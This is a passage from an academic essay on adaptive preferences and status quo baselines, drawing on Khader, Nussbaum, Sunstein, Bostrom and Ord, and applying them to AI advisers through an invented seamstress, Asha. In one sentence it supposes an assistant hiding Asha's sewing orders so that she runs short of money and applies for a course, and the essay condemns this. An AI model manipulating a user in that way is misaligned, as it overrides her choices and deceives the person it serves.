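3. We do not think she would have formed it under favourable conditions.

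Khader deliberately keeps "basic flourishing" vague, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the best life. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require that the person adjusted unconsciously or came to think less of what they couldn't have. Three cases show how much the definitions differ. The verdict on the villagers follows Nussbaum's reading of Elster, which requires that a person first wanted the thing they lack.

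| Case | Elster | Khader |
|---|---|---|
| A short man stops wanting to be a basketball star | Adaptive | Not adaptive, because he can flourish without it |
| Villagers have never thought of wanting clean water | Not adaptive, because they had no want to give up | Adaptive |
| Meena deliberately stops wanting the course | Not adaptive, because she planned the change | Adaptive if going without training conflicts with basic flourishing |

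Khader's answers fit the concern about injustice better, and the villagers are a particularly strong case for her definition. But whether the definition covers other cases depends on how much basic flourishing includes. Asha earns a living, and piecework is arguably consistent with her basic flourishing. If so, her preference isn't adaptive in Khader's sense, even though the course unfairly excluded her for years. A developer who used this definition would catch severe deprivation but could miss milder injustice.

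Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes another version from Khader's book, in which the third condition is that people might be persuaded to change the preference after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. This version is easier to test than one that depends on the life a person would otherwise have led, which nobody can observe. The two versions can also give different answers. For example, a woman of seventy might never have stopped wanting to read if her village had had a school, but no teacher could now persuade her to start.

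Khader argues that people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of life, and that they often resist in one part what they accept in another. Jayamma fits this well, since Nussbaum calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity.

### Three ways to misdiagnose people

Khader warns that outsiders can mistake an external constraint for a psychological defect, and so see adaptive preferences where there are none. If Jayamma knew she had a bad deal and had no way out, her silence reflects conditions in the brick industry rather than her wants.

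Outsiders may also misread a trade-off. Khader describes a woman who risks exposure to HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, on whom she depends for income and physical safety. She may care about her health as much as anyone does but risk it for something she needs more urgently. Khader allows that a rational choice can still express an adaptive preference. In such cases, she would change the conditions and leave the preference alone. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why we should then call the preference adaptive. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar objection with the case of a mother who can't feed her daughter and marries her to a man with a secure income so that the daughter will survive. The objection seems right, since the mother needs food for her daughter and doesn't need to change her mind about what is good.

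The remaining mistake is to see a different way of living well as deprivation. An outsider could easily make this mistake by taking Hamida Khala's wish to return to the veil as proof of oppression.

All three mistakes are easy to make when judging by behaviour alone, because a log of clicks or purchases doesn't record why someone went without something. A developer who used such data to find and correct adaptive preferences would often correct people whose preferences had nothing wrong with them.

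Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are good for people whether or not they want them. A development worker starts with the minimal idea of flourishing and talks with the people concerned to try to understand how a suspect preference affects their lives. Together they fill in what flourishing means in that setting and look for a strategy for change. The strategy may involve changing the conditions people live in, and more income isn't always enough. Khader gives the example of a woman whose husband becomes more violent because she earns more.

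An AI assistant could hold some of these conversations and ask Asha why she doesn't want to take the course, but it couldn't make it safe to refuse a violent husband. Khader also admits that some people don't prefer to flourish, and counts them as the difficult cases for her theory. In those cases, the development worker must eventually choose between what the person says she wants and the idea of flourishing that led the worker to start the conversation.

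## Objections: when an adjusted want may still be a good guide

Several philosophers think the development worker should usually side with the woman. They accept that people fit their wants to their circumstances, but they doubt that this makes the wants untrustworthy or gives anyone else a right to act against them.

### Wants that survive reflection

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that it is often rational to fit one's wants to one's options. In his view, preferences ordinarily give people reasons to act, although other reasons can outweigh them, and a preference doesn't stop giving a reason just because it suits what is available. He separates the rational cases from the irrational ones by the person's own judgment, so a preference is worth acting on if she endorses it when she reflects on it.

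Bruckner admits that it is hard to say how much reflection this takes. Almost nobody could meet a requirement to have full information about every alternative, but people can also reflect on and endorse preferences that make no sense together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, a later reply to Colburn, Bruckner (2011) adds that people should reflect on how a preference formed as well as on what it is for. He also suspects Colburn of confusing the causes of a preference with the reasons that justify it.

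That distinction helps with Asha's case. She took up sewing because the course excluded women at the time, but she can cite her customers, her speed and the hours that suit her as reasons to continue. Learning what caused her preference doesn't make any of these a worse reason. If she knows the history, thinks about it and still prefers sewing, she has a reason to sew under Bruckner's test, which seems right.

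But people reflect using beliefs that their circumstances have also shaped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She lives this way willingly, not in exchange for favours, and she may well endorse it on reflection, because she will be relying on her belief that her interests matter less. Bruckner could answer that his test is for working out what she has reason to do, not whether her marriage is fair. This is a good answer, but it doesn't resolve the objection about injustice.

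The philosopher Dale Dorsey raises a more basic doubt. He argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because they are adaptive, though he takes no position on whether they are troubling. In a pair of invented cases that supports him, two women accept beatings from their husbands. One grew up in a place where husbands beat their wives and no wife could leave. The other had money, an education and parents who would have taken her in, but a preacher convinced her that beatings are good for wives. Only the first woman adapted to her options, yet her acceptance seems no worse a justification for the beatings than the second woman's. Conversely, Nussbaum adapted when she lost her hope of becoming a great opera singer, and nothing went wrong.

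Defenders of the argument can concede most of this and still say that adaptation could be a warning sign that something else is wrong, as a cough can be a sign of pneumonia. They can also object that it is circular to defend an arrangement by citing a want that the arrangement produced, as in the fox's case. How the want arose does matter there. But the defence would be just as poor if the arrangement had produced the want through propaganda rather than adaptation, so Dorsey is still right that adaptation has no special importance.

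### Disabled people's satisfaction

Many disabled people say they value their lives as disabled people, and others often attribute this to coping. Surveys can show how common such satisfaction is, but not whether we should trust it. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued that Nussbaum's approach has to dismiss such satisfaction. As Barnes reads Nussbaum, a physical disability is the absence of a basic good such as bodily health, so anyone who prefers a disabled life must have adapted to something worse.

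Barnes developed her reply in *The Minority Body* (2016), which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises. She argues that if limited options make disabled people's contentment suspect, they should also make men's contentment suspect, because men can't get pregnant. Yet nobody thinks that a man who likes being male is merely coping. We can't assume that being disabled is worse than being male when deciding whom to believe, because that is the point in dispute. Barnes adds that disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group wrongs them. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) quotes her comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

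The reviewers worry that this argument also counts against accepting what disabled people say about their lives. If we can't assume that they are worse off in order to dismiss what they say, perhaps we can't assume that they aren't worse off in order to accept it. But accepting it doesn't require any such assumption, because we normally believe what people say about their own lives unless we have a reason not to.

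The harder problem for Barnes is that the same trust would extend to Jayamma, the brick carrier who did not protest her pay. In 2009, Barnes proposed distrusting preferences shaped by social wrongs, such as an abused wife's, while trusting those that come from facts about the person herself, such as her sex, sexuality or disability. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) objects that society often determines whether a condition is disabling. For instance, deafness wouldn't be a disability in a largely deaf society that communicated by signing.

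Begon still accepts most of what disabled people say about their lives, because deafness or blindness needn't deprive anyone of a central capability. Being able to use one's senses needn't mean using all five. Begon is more doubtful when someone has lacked such a capability. Suppose employers shut a deaf man out of meaningful work, and he concludes that such work isn't an important part of a good life. This may be rational for him, since longing for the work would only make him miserable. But his conclusion would be a poor reason to decide that deaf people, or people in general, have no claim to meaningful work.

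Begon therefore separates two meanings of "adaptive". A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, and *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, since he would be better off with the grapes but has no right to them. A mother who would rather go hungry so that her children can eat may have a preference that is only justice adaptive. She knows what she cares about, but her acceptance of hunger does not justify giving her less food. A kidnap victim's preference is adaptive in both senses if he no longer wants to be free.

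This distinction allows a critic to set a preference aside in questions of justice without calling the person irrational. Begon also tries to avoid the circularity in Nussbaum's method, which seems to consult people about the list of capabilities only if they already value what is on it. Begon instead counts people's rejection of an opportunity only if they have had that opportunity.

But Begon words this requirement in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same preference. In one version, a preference is suspect if the person formed it while lacking the capability, and in the other, if she has never experienced the capability. A woman paralysed in an accident at forty might now say that mobility matters less than she used to think. Her view is suspect only in the first version, because she formed it without mobility but had forty years' experience of it. She knows more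 about how life with mobility compares to life without it than people who have always been able to walk. Begon's remarks on severe paralysis suggest setting the woman's view aside, which seems a mistake.

### Bargains that look like adapted wants

Khader warned that outsiders can misread a trade-off as an adaptive preference. The philosopher Uma Narayan had already described how this happens in *Minds of Their Own* (2002). She discusses the Pirzadi, women of a Sufi community in India who live in relative seclusion and wear a burqa in public. Outsiders tend to imagine such women either as prisoners, who veil only because someone forces them to, or as dupes, who believe everything their culture teaches them.

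The Pirzadi women fit neither description. They complain that the burqa is hot and makes them trip into drains, and joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education. But they also care about their reputation and their elders' approval, and some use the burqa as cover to go to the cinema when their husbands think they are at the bazaar. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020) cites another of Narayan's observations, that the women depend partly on income from a shrine whose appeal rests on their visible purity.

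Narayan describes this as choosing a bundle of things the women want and things they don't, when they lack the power to take the bundle apart. She also calls it "bargaining with patriarchy", Deniz Kandiyoti's phrase for the strategies women adopt within the constraints they face. A choice between bundles reveals little about how much someone values each part. Suppose one woman values the veil itself at −3 and the income and standing that come with it at 8, while another values the veil at 3 and the rest at 2. Each values the bundle at 5, so if having neither part is worth 0, both women will veil. A system that learned only from this choice couldn't tell that the first woman would be glad to keep the income and lose the veil.

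Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, rereads Nussbaum's cases in this way. Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband, preferred a home without beatings, but she thought her only alternative was living on the street, which she considered worse. She left once she discovered that her family would take her back. The women of Andhra Pradesh surely never preferred dirty water to clean. On Baber's reading, they had seen no sign that anything could change until the government programme taught them that it could.

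Baber contrasts Vasanti with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that her values had changed. Unlike Vasanti, who took the better option when it appeared, the hostage resisted it. Baber concludes that real changes of preference happen but are probably rare among poor women.

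This reading is convincing for Vasanti but more speculative for Jayamma. Baber writes that Jayamma would jump at a better job, but nobody offered her one, and Baber knows of her only through Nussbaum's account.

Baber also doubts that surveys show what women want when many of them say a husband can be justified in beating his wife, as 96% did in one survey in Rwanda. The women may be reporting the local rules instead. In Nigeria, the share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and across several countries, women with more education and wealth were less likely to accept it. Baber takes this to show that information about other ways of living leads women to separate what is customary from what is right. But the same figures would fit if women had truly accepted the beatings and then changed their minds.

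### Weak evidence and the right to override

The objections so far make it harder to identify an adapted want. Narayan also denies that other people may correct one by force. She opposes laws against veiling because a state that makes women unveil exposes them to police surveillance just as surely as one that makes them veil. She asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while they scrub their faces.

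Narayan would protect a normal adult's choice from state coercion, even if it was made under strong social pressure, as long as the person was not seriously mentally impaired or outright coerced by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this standard too weak as a general account of autonomy, because oppressive norms can damage people's ability to direct their lives without making them ill, but accepts that it may suit questions about state interference. Both points seem right. We can leave people free to act on a choice without treating it as proof that their lives are going well.

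There are two claims here that critics of current preferences need to keep apart. One is that a want is weak evidence of what is good for the person. The other is that somebody else may override it. An invented calculation shows how modest the claim about evidence can be. An adviser starts with even odds on whether the course would suit Asha, and then Asha says that she doesn't want it. Of the women whom the course wouldn't suit, 90% say this. Without a history of exclusion, 20% of the women whom it would suit would say so too, but after years of exclusion, 70% do. The chance that the course wouldn't suit Asha, given her answer, is then

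$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx 0.82$$

without the exclusion, and

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.7}\approx 0.56$$

with it. Adaptation has made her answer much less informative, but the answer still favours sewing. It would count in favour of the course only if the women whom the course suits were *more* likely to turn it down than the women whom it doesn't. So the suspicion that Asha has adapted is a reason to find out more about her. It isn't a reason to assume that she would benefit from the opposite of what she asks for.

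Even if the adviser became 95% sure that the course would suit her, it would need a further argument to justify acting against her wishes. Khader gives several reasons for caution about "hard paternalism", which places heavy burdens on what a person has chosen. People may depend on an unjust arrangement in ways that outsiders can't see, as the Pirzadi women depend on the shrine. Their resistance to a reform can also be evidence of what is wrong with it. And overriding them can strengthen the prejudice that they are poor judges of their own interests. For example, Khader says that restricting beauty practices might reduce sexism but deprive disabled women of a way to challenge the assumption that they have no sexuality.

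An assistant doesn't override Asha's choice by mentioning the course or asking why she isn't interested. If it hid sewing orders from her so that she would run short of money and apply for the course, it would be interfering in just the way Khader opposes. In other decisions, there may be no choice of Asha's to override. A system that divides a training budget between towns can give little weight to how strongly each town asks for training, and everyone who receives an offer can still refuse it. Begon's idea of a justice adaptive preference is most useful in such decisions, because the system can discount weak demand without judging how well people run their own lives.

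### What the argument assumes about value

Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts depend on some standard of a good life. Elster's depends only on autonomy, but autonomy is also a value. Begon's depends on an account of what people are entitled to. Even the modest claim that Asha's want is weak evidence of her welfare assumes that her welfare is something distinct from that want.

Baber's argument shows how much even someone who thinks that nothing is objectively valuable can criticise. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, so people can prefer things that they don't crave or have never heard of. A dieter may have stopped craving cheese, but she still prefers it to tofu and would be better off if someone invented a Stilton that didn't make her gain weight. In the same way, if Jayamma would take a better job, we can criticise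 the kiln for denying her one without any theory of human flourishing.

This argument fails once the ranking itself changes. If the Stockholm hostage, fully informed, really preferred to leave with the robbers, her present ranking would give Baber no grounds for saying she would be better off staying behind. Baber holds that satisfying preferences is intrinsically valuable, and so isn't a sceptic about value.

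A thorough sceptic can still offer conditional criticism, which starts from something the person already cares about. If Asha wants her choices not to depend on a rule that kept women out, and her dislike of the course does depend on that rule, she has a reason by her own standards to reconsider that dislike. Her neighbour Meena, who deliberately stopped wanting the course, may resent having had to do so. The sceptic can point these things out without claiming that the exclusion was objectively wrong. But this kind of criticism won't work on the Deferential Wife, who may fully endorse her own wants.

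Appealing to what people would have wanted in other circumstances doesn't help the sceptic much. If the course had always been open to Asha, she would have rated it above piecework. If she had grown up rich, she might have looked down on both, and if she had grown up even poorer, she might have been grateful for less than she earns now. These possible Ashas want different things, and somebody has to decide which of them should influence the advice the real Asha gets. The Asha who always had access to the course is a natural choice for anyone who thinks the exclusion was unfair. But a sceptic who can't appeal to unfairness as an objective fact has to ask whether Asha herself cares what she would have wanted, and that is a question about her actual wants.

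Rejecting objective values doesn't by itself justify building an AI system that simply satisfies current wants, because if nothing is objectively valuable, neither is satisfying those wants. The developer also has to decide whose wants count. The contractor who buys Asha's garments may want her to keep sewing for low pay, and either ignoring that want or giving it the same weight as hers is a moral decision. Even if only Asha's wants count, someone has to choose between those she has today and those she would have after a month on the course.

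A developer can reply that they just care about people getting what they want, which is a coherent thing to care about. But another developer might just as coherently care about women having access to training, and scepticism about objective value gives no reason to prefer one concern over the other.

Being unsure what is valuable is a better reason to rely on people's current wants than believing that nothing is. A developer who believes that some lives are better than others, but doesn't trust their own judgement about which, has good reason to defer to Asha, who knows far more about her own life. Following people's stated wishes also makes it harder for developers to impose their mistakes on everyone. But deferring to Asha because of what she knows means treating her wants as evidence, and that evidence is weakest where she has never had the chance to find out what she is missing. The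 developer's uncertainty is then also a reason to have the system tell her about the course.

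## Whether present circumstances are a neutral starting point for counting gains

Even an AI adviser that knew exactly what was good for Asha could favour the arrangement that kept women off the training course, if it counted any improvement on her present life as a benefit. Developers may like this starting point because it looks neutral. The adviser seems only to check whether things have got better, without taking a position on who should have what.

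### Sunstein on neutrality

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used an old dispute over working hours to criticise this idea of neutrality. New York had prohibited bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty hours a week. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck down the law in *Lochner v. New York*, by five votes to four. According to *The Return of Lochner* (Colby and Smith, 2015), the majority reasoned that the law interfered with freedom of contract, and that neither the bakers' health nor their weak bargaining position made it necessary.

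In the 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, Sunstein argued that the justices' main mistake was to treat the market organised by the common law as part of nature. An employer controls the ovens because property law lets him have anyone who uses them without permission removed. A baker without ovens has to work for someone who has them, and the hours they agree on are then enforceable under contract law. So the state had shaped the working day before New York limited it. On Sunstein's reading, the justices demanded a justification for the limit but not for the older rules of property and contract.

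Two later decisions on minimum wages for women show how much the starting point matters. Suppose a worker needs $16 an hour to live on and her employer pays $12. By the Court's 1923 reasoning, a minimum wage would take the missing $4 from an employer who hadn't caused her poverty. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage, reasoning that without one the public would have to make up the shortfall and in effect subsidise the employer. The baseline was the market wage in the first decision and a living wage in the second.

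Sunstein's history is open to doubt. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) denies that the justices saw the common law as part of nature, that they set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and that a change of baseline ended the period. In a later blog post, Bernstein adds that the Court upheld every other limit on working hours that came before it. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that the 1987 article was not a work of legal history, though he thought Bernstein's picture incomplete. This dispute doesn't undermine the argument about neutrality, which depends on how property and contract work, not on what judges believed in 1905. Asha's piece rate also depends on rules, such as who may enrol on the course and whether a minimum wage covers people who work at home.

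Sunstein concluded that a government needs reasons for leaving things as they are, just as it does for changing them. Bennett (1994), in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good enough reason. He also points out that Sunstein himself relies on the status quo when he calls for extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, which is roughly how American law already treated them. The complaint is fair, but it shows that judging without relying on the present is hard, not that the present is neutral.

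In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), Sunstein extended the argument to preferences. If the law affects what people have, and what they have affects what they want, a government that follows existing preferences is partly following its own earlier decisions. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* quotes his criticism of an economic view that equates welfare with satisfying existing preferences "as measured by willingness to pay". Sunstein thought a democracy might depart from people's private preferences in three situations: when those preferences had adapted to unjust conditions, when citizens had collectively chosen different aspirations, and when choices such as addictive ones damaged people's lives over time.

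There is decent evidence that what people have affects what they want, even where no injustice is involved. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then offered them a swap. About 90% kept what they had, although by chance about half should have received the gift they liked less. In another study, two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. Of those with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

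An AI system that asked the customers what they wanted would therefore find majorities for two opposite services. The electricity study is harder to interpret than the mug experiment because people used to power cuts may already own lamps and generators, which make a cheap supply a better deal for them. But owning that equipment would also be an effect of where they started.

### How standard measures inherit the starting point

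Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose an app that plans orders and deliveries saves Asha and her contractor a combined $100 a week. The table gives their weekly incomes under several invented arrangements.

| | Contractor | Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $900 | $100 |
| App, with most of the savings going to the contractor | $995 | $105 |
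| App, with the savings split equally | $950 | $150 |
| No app, but a pay rise for Asha | $880 | $120 |

Both versions of the app are Pareto improvements on today. The first widens the gap between the two incomes from $800 to $890, and the second leaves it at $800. The Pareto criterion can't rank them, because moving from either one to the other makes somebody worse off. The pay rise isn't a Pareto improvement, since the contractor loses $20. If they had started with $500 each, the first version of the app wouldn't be one either, because Asha would lose $395.

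The Pareto criterion doesn't imply that today's incomes are fair, and it doesn't evaluate changes that hurt anyone. But a developer who lets a system make only Pareto improvements prohibits those changes, which protects the contractor's $900 much more than it protects Asha's $100.

The other standard measure is willingness to pay, which lets an analyst recommend changes that hurt some people if the total gain in dollars is larger than the total loss. It scales with wealth. Suppose that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their wealth *w*, so that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If a benefit is worth 0.01 units of welfare, the most they would pay for it is the amount *p* at which

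$$\ln w-\ln(w-p)=0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=(1-e^{-0.01})\,w\approx0.01\,w$$

For the same gain in welfare, someone with $10,000 would pay about $100 and someone with $100,000 would pay about $1,000. If an AI company can serve either nine people with $10,000 each or one person with $100,000, the nine would pay about $900 in total, which is less than the one person would pay. Ranking the options by willingness to pay therefore puts the one person first, even though the nine together would gain nine times as much welfare.

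Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's dollars. Under the assumptions here, each of the nine would get ten times the weight. The correction requires comparing different people's welfare, which Lionel Robbins thought nobody could do scientifically. Other economists leave the dollars unweighted and say governments should redistribute through taxes. That is reasonable if governments do so, but the company can't count on it.

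Analysts sometimes ask instead how much money people would accept to give something up. The two answers are nearly the same for small benefits but diverge for large ones. By the same formula, someone with $10,000 would pay at most about $6,300 for a benefit worth a full unit of welfare, but would want about $17,200 to give it up. So if a contractor wants to monitor home workers with AI, someone must decide who owns the workers' privacy before anyone can put a dollar value on it. The value depends on whether the workers must buy it from the contractor or the contractor must buy it from them.

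*Regulatory Reform* likens the Lochner-era Court to modern reformers who favour cost-benefit analysis. It finds that both preferred value-neutral law to legislators' value choices and were sceptical of redistribution.

Work on the value of AI often uses measures of this kind. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used online choice experiments to estimate how much Americans would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, from which they estimated that these tools gave American consumers about $97 billion of benefit in 2024. The figure is useful because national accounts omit most of that benefit. But a well-paid consultant who uses a chatbot to plan holidays may ask for more money than a cleaner who relies on it to understand letters from the hospital, and the consultant's use would then count as more valuable in the total.

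According to Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, economists generally judge AI by output, productivity, income, expected utility or consumer surplus, which is what people would pay minus what they do pay. One of Ruan's examples is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which found that AI help made customer support staff more productive, especially the less experienced ones. Ruan points out that such results don't show how workers, firms and customers divided the gains. Growth forecasts, such as those that Charles Jones compared in 2026, wouldn't show this either, because they count a dollar of output the same whoever receives it.

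Ruan proposes to measure value by a system's "counterfactual, distribution-sensitive contribution" to people's capabilities to flourish. This measure would account for who gains, but it still needs a baseline, because a counterfactual contribution is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. Ruan lists the baseline among the choices that evaluators must make explicit.

### The reversal test

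Bostrom and Ord devised a test for whether someone favours the present merely because it is the present. They wrote about technologies that might raise human intelligence, but the test applies to any quantity that could go up or down.

Suppose someone thinks that raising the quantity would have bad consequences overall. The reversal test asks them whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad as well, they are committed to a claim about the function *f* that gives the goodness of the consequences at each level. At the present level $\lambda_0$, and for small changes $\varepsilon$,

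$$f(\lambda_0-\varepsilon)<f(\lambda_0)\quad\text{and}\quad f(\lambda_0+\varepsilon)<f(\lambda_0)$$

The objector's view implies that the present level is a local peak, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most levels aren't peaks, so it would be a coincidence if we were at one, and Bostrom and Ord say the objector must explain why we are. If the objector can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

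Someone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity might be able to explain why it should stay where it is. Evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably tuned the size of the human heart relative to the body. The costs of the transition may be too high, or the change too risky. Or the objector may hold that we have no moral reason to bring better-off people into existence or to turn ourselves into very different people. Bostrom and Ord think that none of these explanations works for intelligence.

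An invented AI policy shows how the test might work. A government pays for each low-income adult to have 20 hours a month with an AI tutor, at $1 an hour. A proposal would raise this to 40 hours. Opponents say that people would come to depend on the tutor and stop working things out for themselves.

We first ask the opponents whether 10 hours would be better than 20. If they say yes, they pass the test, because they are applying their worry about dependence consistently. If they say no, they have to explain why 20 hours is about right. The fact that the budget covered 20 hours in the scheme's first year doesn't explain this. They could say that people get most of the value from the first hours, which is plausible, but this shows only that the benefit peaks somewhere, not that it peaks near 20. They could also point out that 40 hours is a large change. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test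 is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range is more likely to contain a peak.

The *double* reversal test adds a scenario in which something disturbs the present level. In the original version, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly cancels the damage. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they have ever been. Nobody would poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that, if so, the enhancement would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

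Suppose the tutor's price doubles to $2 an hour, so that $20 buys only 10 hours, and the government raises the budget to $40 to keep everyone at 20. Then the price falls back to $1, and the $40 buys 40 hours. "Keeping things as they are" could now mean keeping the 20 hours or keeping the $40. If the opponents would leave the budget alone and let people have their 40 hours, dependence can't have worried them very much, and they should have supported the original proposal, which had the same cost and result. But they might want to cut the budget and spend the other $20 on clinics, which wouldn't be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. So the test can show that they object to the spending rather than to dependence, but it can't show that this objection is wrong.

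This may be typical of economic policy, where Bostrom and Ord themselves notice that the tests seem to change fewer minds. They suggest that people may be less biased about these policies because they have more experience with them. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they miss one way of meeting the burden of proof.

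The reversal test also applies directly to a distribution. Someone may think it would be bad to move $10 a week from the contractor to Asha. If they don't think it would be good to move $10 the other way either, they need to explain why $900 and $100 is the right split. A defender of equal incomes could easily explain why $500 each is right, since moving money in either direction would create inequality. A defender of $900 and $100 might say that the contractor has a right to the money, whatever the consequences of moving it. The reversal test doesn't address that reply, because Bostrom and Ord set aside moral limits that don't depend on consequences.

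### Reasons to start from the present

People make plans around what they have. Asha may have bought a sewing machine on credit because she expected orders to continue. Sunstein himself, in a passage that Bennett quotes, defends existing property because secure holdings let people plan and invest, and protect them from arbitrary state action. Bennett sees a tension between this defence and reviewing property case by case, since many small, sensible changes by a government could add up to the insecurity that Sunstein fears.

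That is a good reason to change things slowly and predictably, and to compensate people who relied on the old rules, but a weaker reason to leave the contractor with nine times Asha's income. An expectation of keeping an advantage deserves less protection if the advantage came from excluding others. And if property matters because it makes people independent, that is a reason for Asha to have more of it.

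Transition costs also matter. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system. Hardly anyone doubts that metric units are better, but switching might cost more than it is worth. Suppose the course would take Asha six months and cost her $100 a week in lost income, about $2,600 in all, and she would earn $50 a week more afterwards. She would need a year of the higher pay to break even. That might be a good investment at thirty and a bad one just before retirement, so an adviser that ignored her present situation would give poor advice. But Asha faces the cost now partly because the course refused her when she was younger and had no customers to lose. This gives the town a reason to pay for her six months, but it doesn't make her present income the right baseline.

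Existing practices can contain knowledge that nobody has written down. Conservatives since Edmund Burke have argued that a lasting custom may solve problems its critics haven't noticed. Home sewing, for instance, may fit around children and sick relatives in ways a planner wouldn't see. What Bostrom and Ord say about the similar argument from evolution applies here too. Circumstances change, trial and error misses some improvements, and a trait can survive for reasons unrelated to our well-being. Piecework at home may have lasted because it suits families, or because it suits contractors, who don't have to pay for a workshop. So the age of a practice is a reason to find out what it does before replacing it, though what we find might favor replacing it.

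The economist James Buchanan gave a more basic reason for starting from the present in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). People who want to change their institutions by agreement have to start from where they are. He thought that anyone who insists on a different starting point is proposing to impose it on people who haven't agreed to it, though he didn't claim that the status quo is just.

This is right about negotiation, but the starting point affects what people will agree to. If Asha and the contractor split the app's savings equally, they end up with $950 and $150. If they had begun with $500 each, the same bargain would have given them $550 each. Both bargains are voluntary, so their consent can't show that the difference between them is fair. Buchanan's argument applies to an AI system that helps people negotiate, which would be useless if it ignored what the contractor had to lose.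 But a system that evaluates the outcome isn't a party to the bargain, so it can compare the outcome with any baseline.

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) offers a different kind of defence. It argues that valuable things deserve some loyalty because they exist, and not only for how much value they have, so we shouldn't swap a good painting for a slightly better one whenever we get the chance. Jacob Nebel has pointed out that if this is right, some of what psychologists call status quo bias may be rational. It would also give Bostrom and Ord's objector a reply, since a person can think that either change would destroy something valuable without thinking that we are at a peak.

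Cohen's argument could justify protecting Asha's craft, or the friendships she has made through her work, from an adviser that would trade them away for a small gain in income. But it applies to particular things, and nobody cherishes the ratio between two people's incomes the way they cherish a painting. Cohen also explicitly refused to be conservative about injustice.

Defending the distribution itself would require an argument about how people came to have what they have. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to their holdings if they acquired them justly or received them from someone who had. On that view the contractor's $900 might be fair, however unequal the split. But Nozick also thought that past injustices require correction, so a defender of Asha's $100 would have to explain the years when the course turned women away.

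## Surveys and cohort studies of how far people adapt

Gabriel's worry about AI systems rests on the premise that deprivation changes what people want, so it matters how many deprived people adapt, and how far. Most surveys measure this only indirectly, by asking people how healthy they are, what they hope to become, how satisfied they feel or whether they think society is fair. The answers may not reflect what a person wants.

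### Reported illness in India

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen later made one of the comparisons well known. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent". Indian families often gave women less food and medical care than men, so Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. He thought they had come to accept poor health as normal.

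Other explanations are possible. Girls often married much older men, so the widows may have been healthier than the widowers because they were younger. "Indifferent" is also a vague word, and a widow may have thought it improper to complain to an official about anything short of a definite illness, even if she very much wanted to be well. Nor did the pattern hold in India's national health survey of 2004, in which older widows reported 13% more illness than older widowers. That survey came sixty years later and covered only older people, so it doesn't refute Sen's reading of Singur, but it does make Singur a weak basis for generalising about widows.

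Sen's other comparison, between Indian states, is a real counterpart to the invented villages that wanted a nurse. Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading". Kerala, where almost all young people could read and life expectancy was about 74, had the highest rate of reported illness in the country. Bihar, where people had less schooling and died younger, had the lowest. An AI system that divided a health budget by reported illness would therefore favour Kerala over Bihar.

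But these figures could arise even if Biharis hadn't lowered their wants. People who see doctors find out which diseases they have, so people in a state with more clinics will report more illness even if everyone wants equally to be healthy. Kerala may also have more illness to report, because its people live longer and so have more time to develop chronic diseases.

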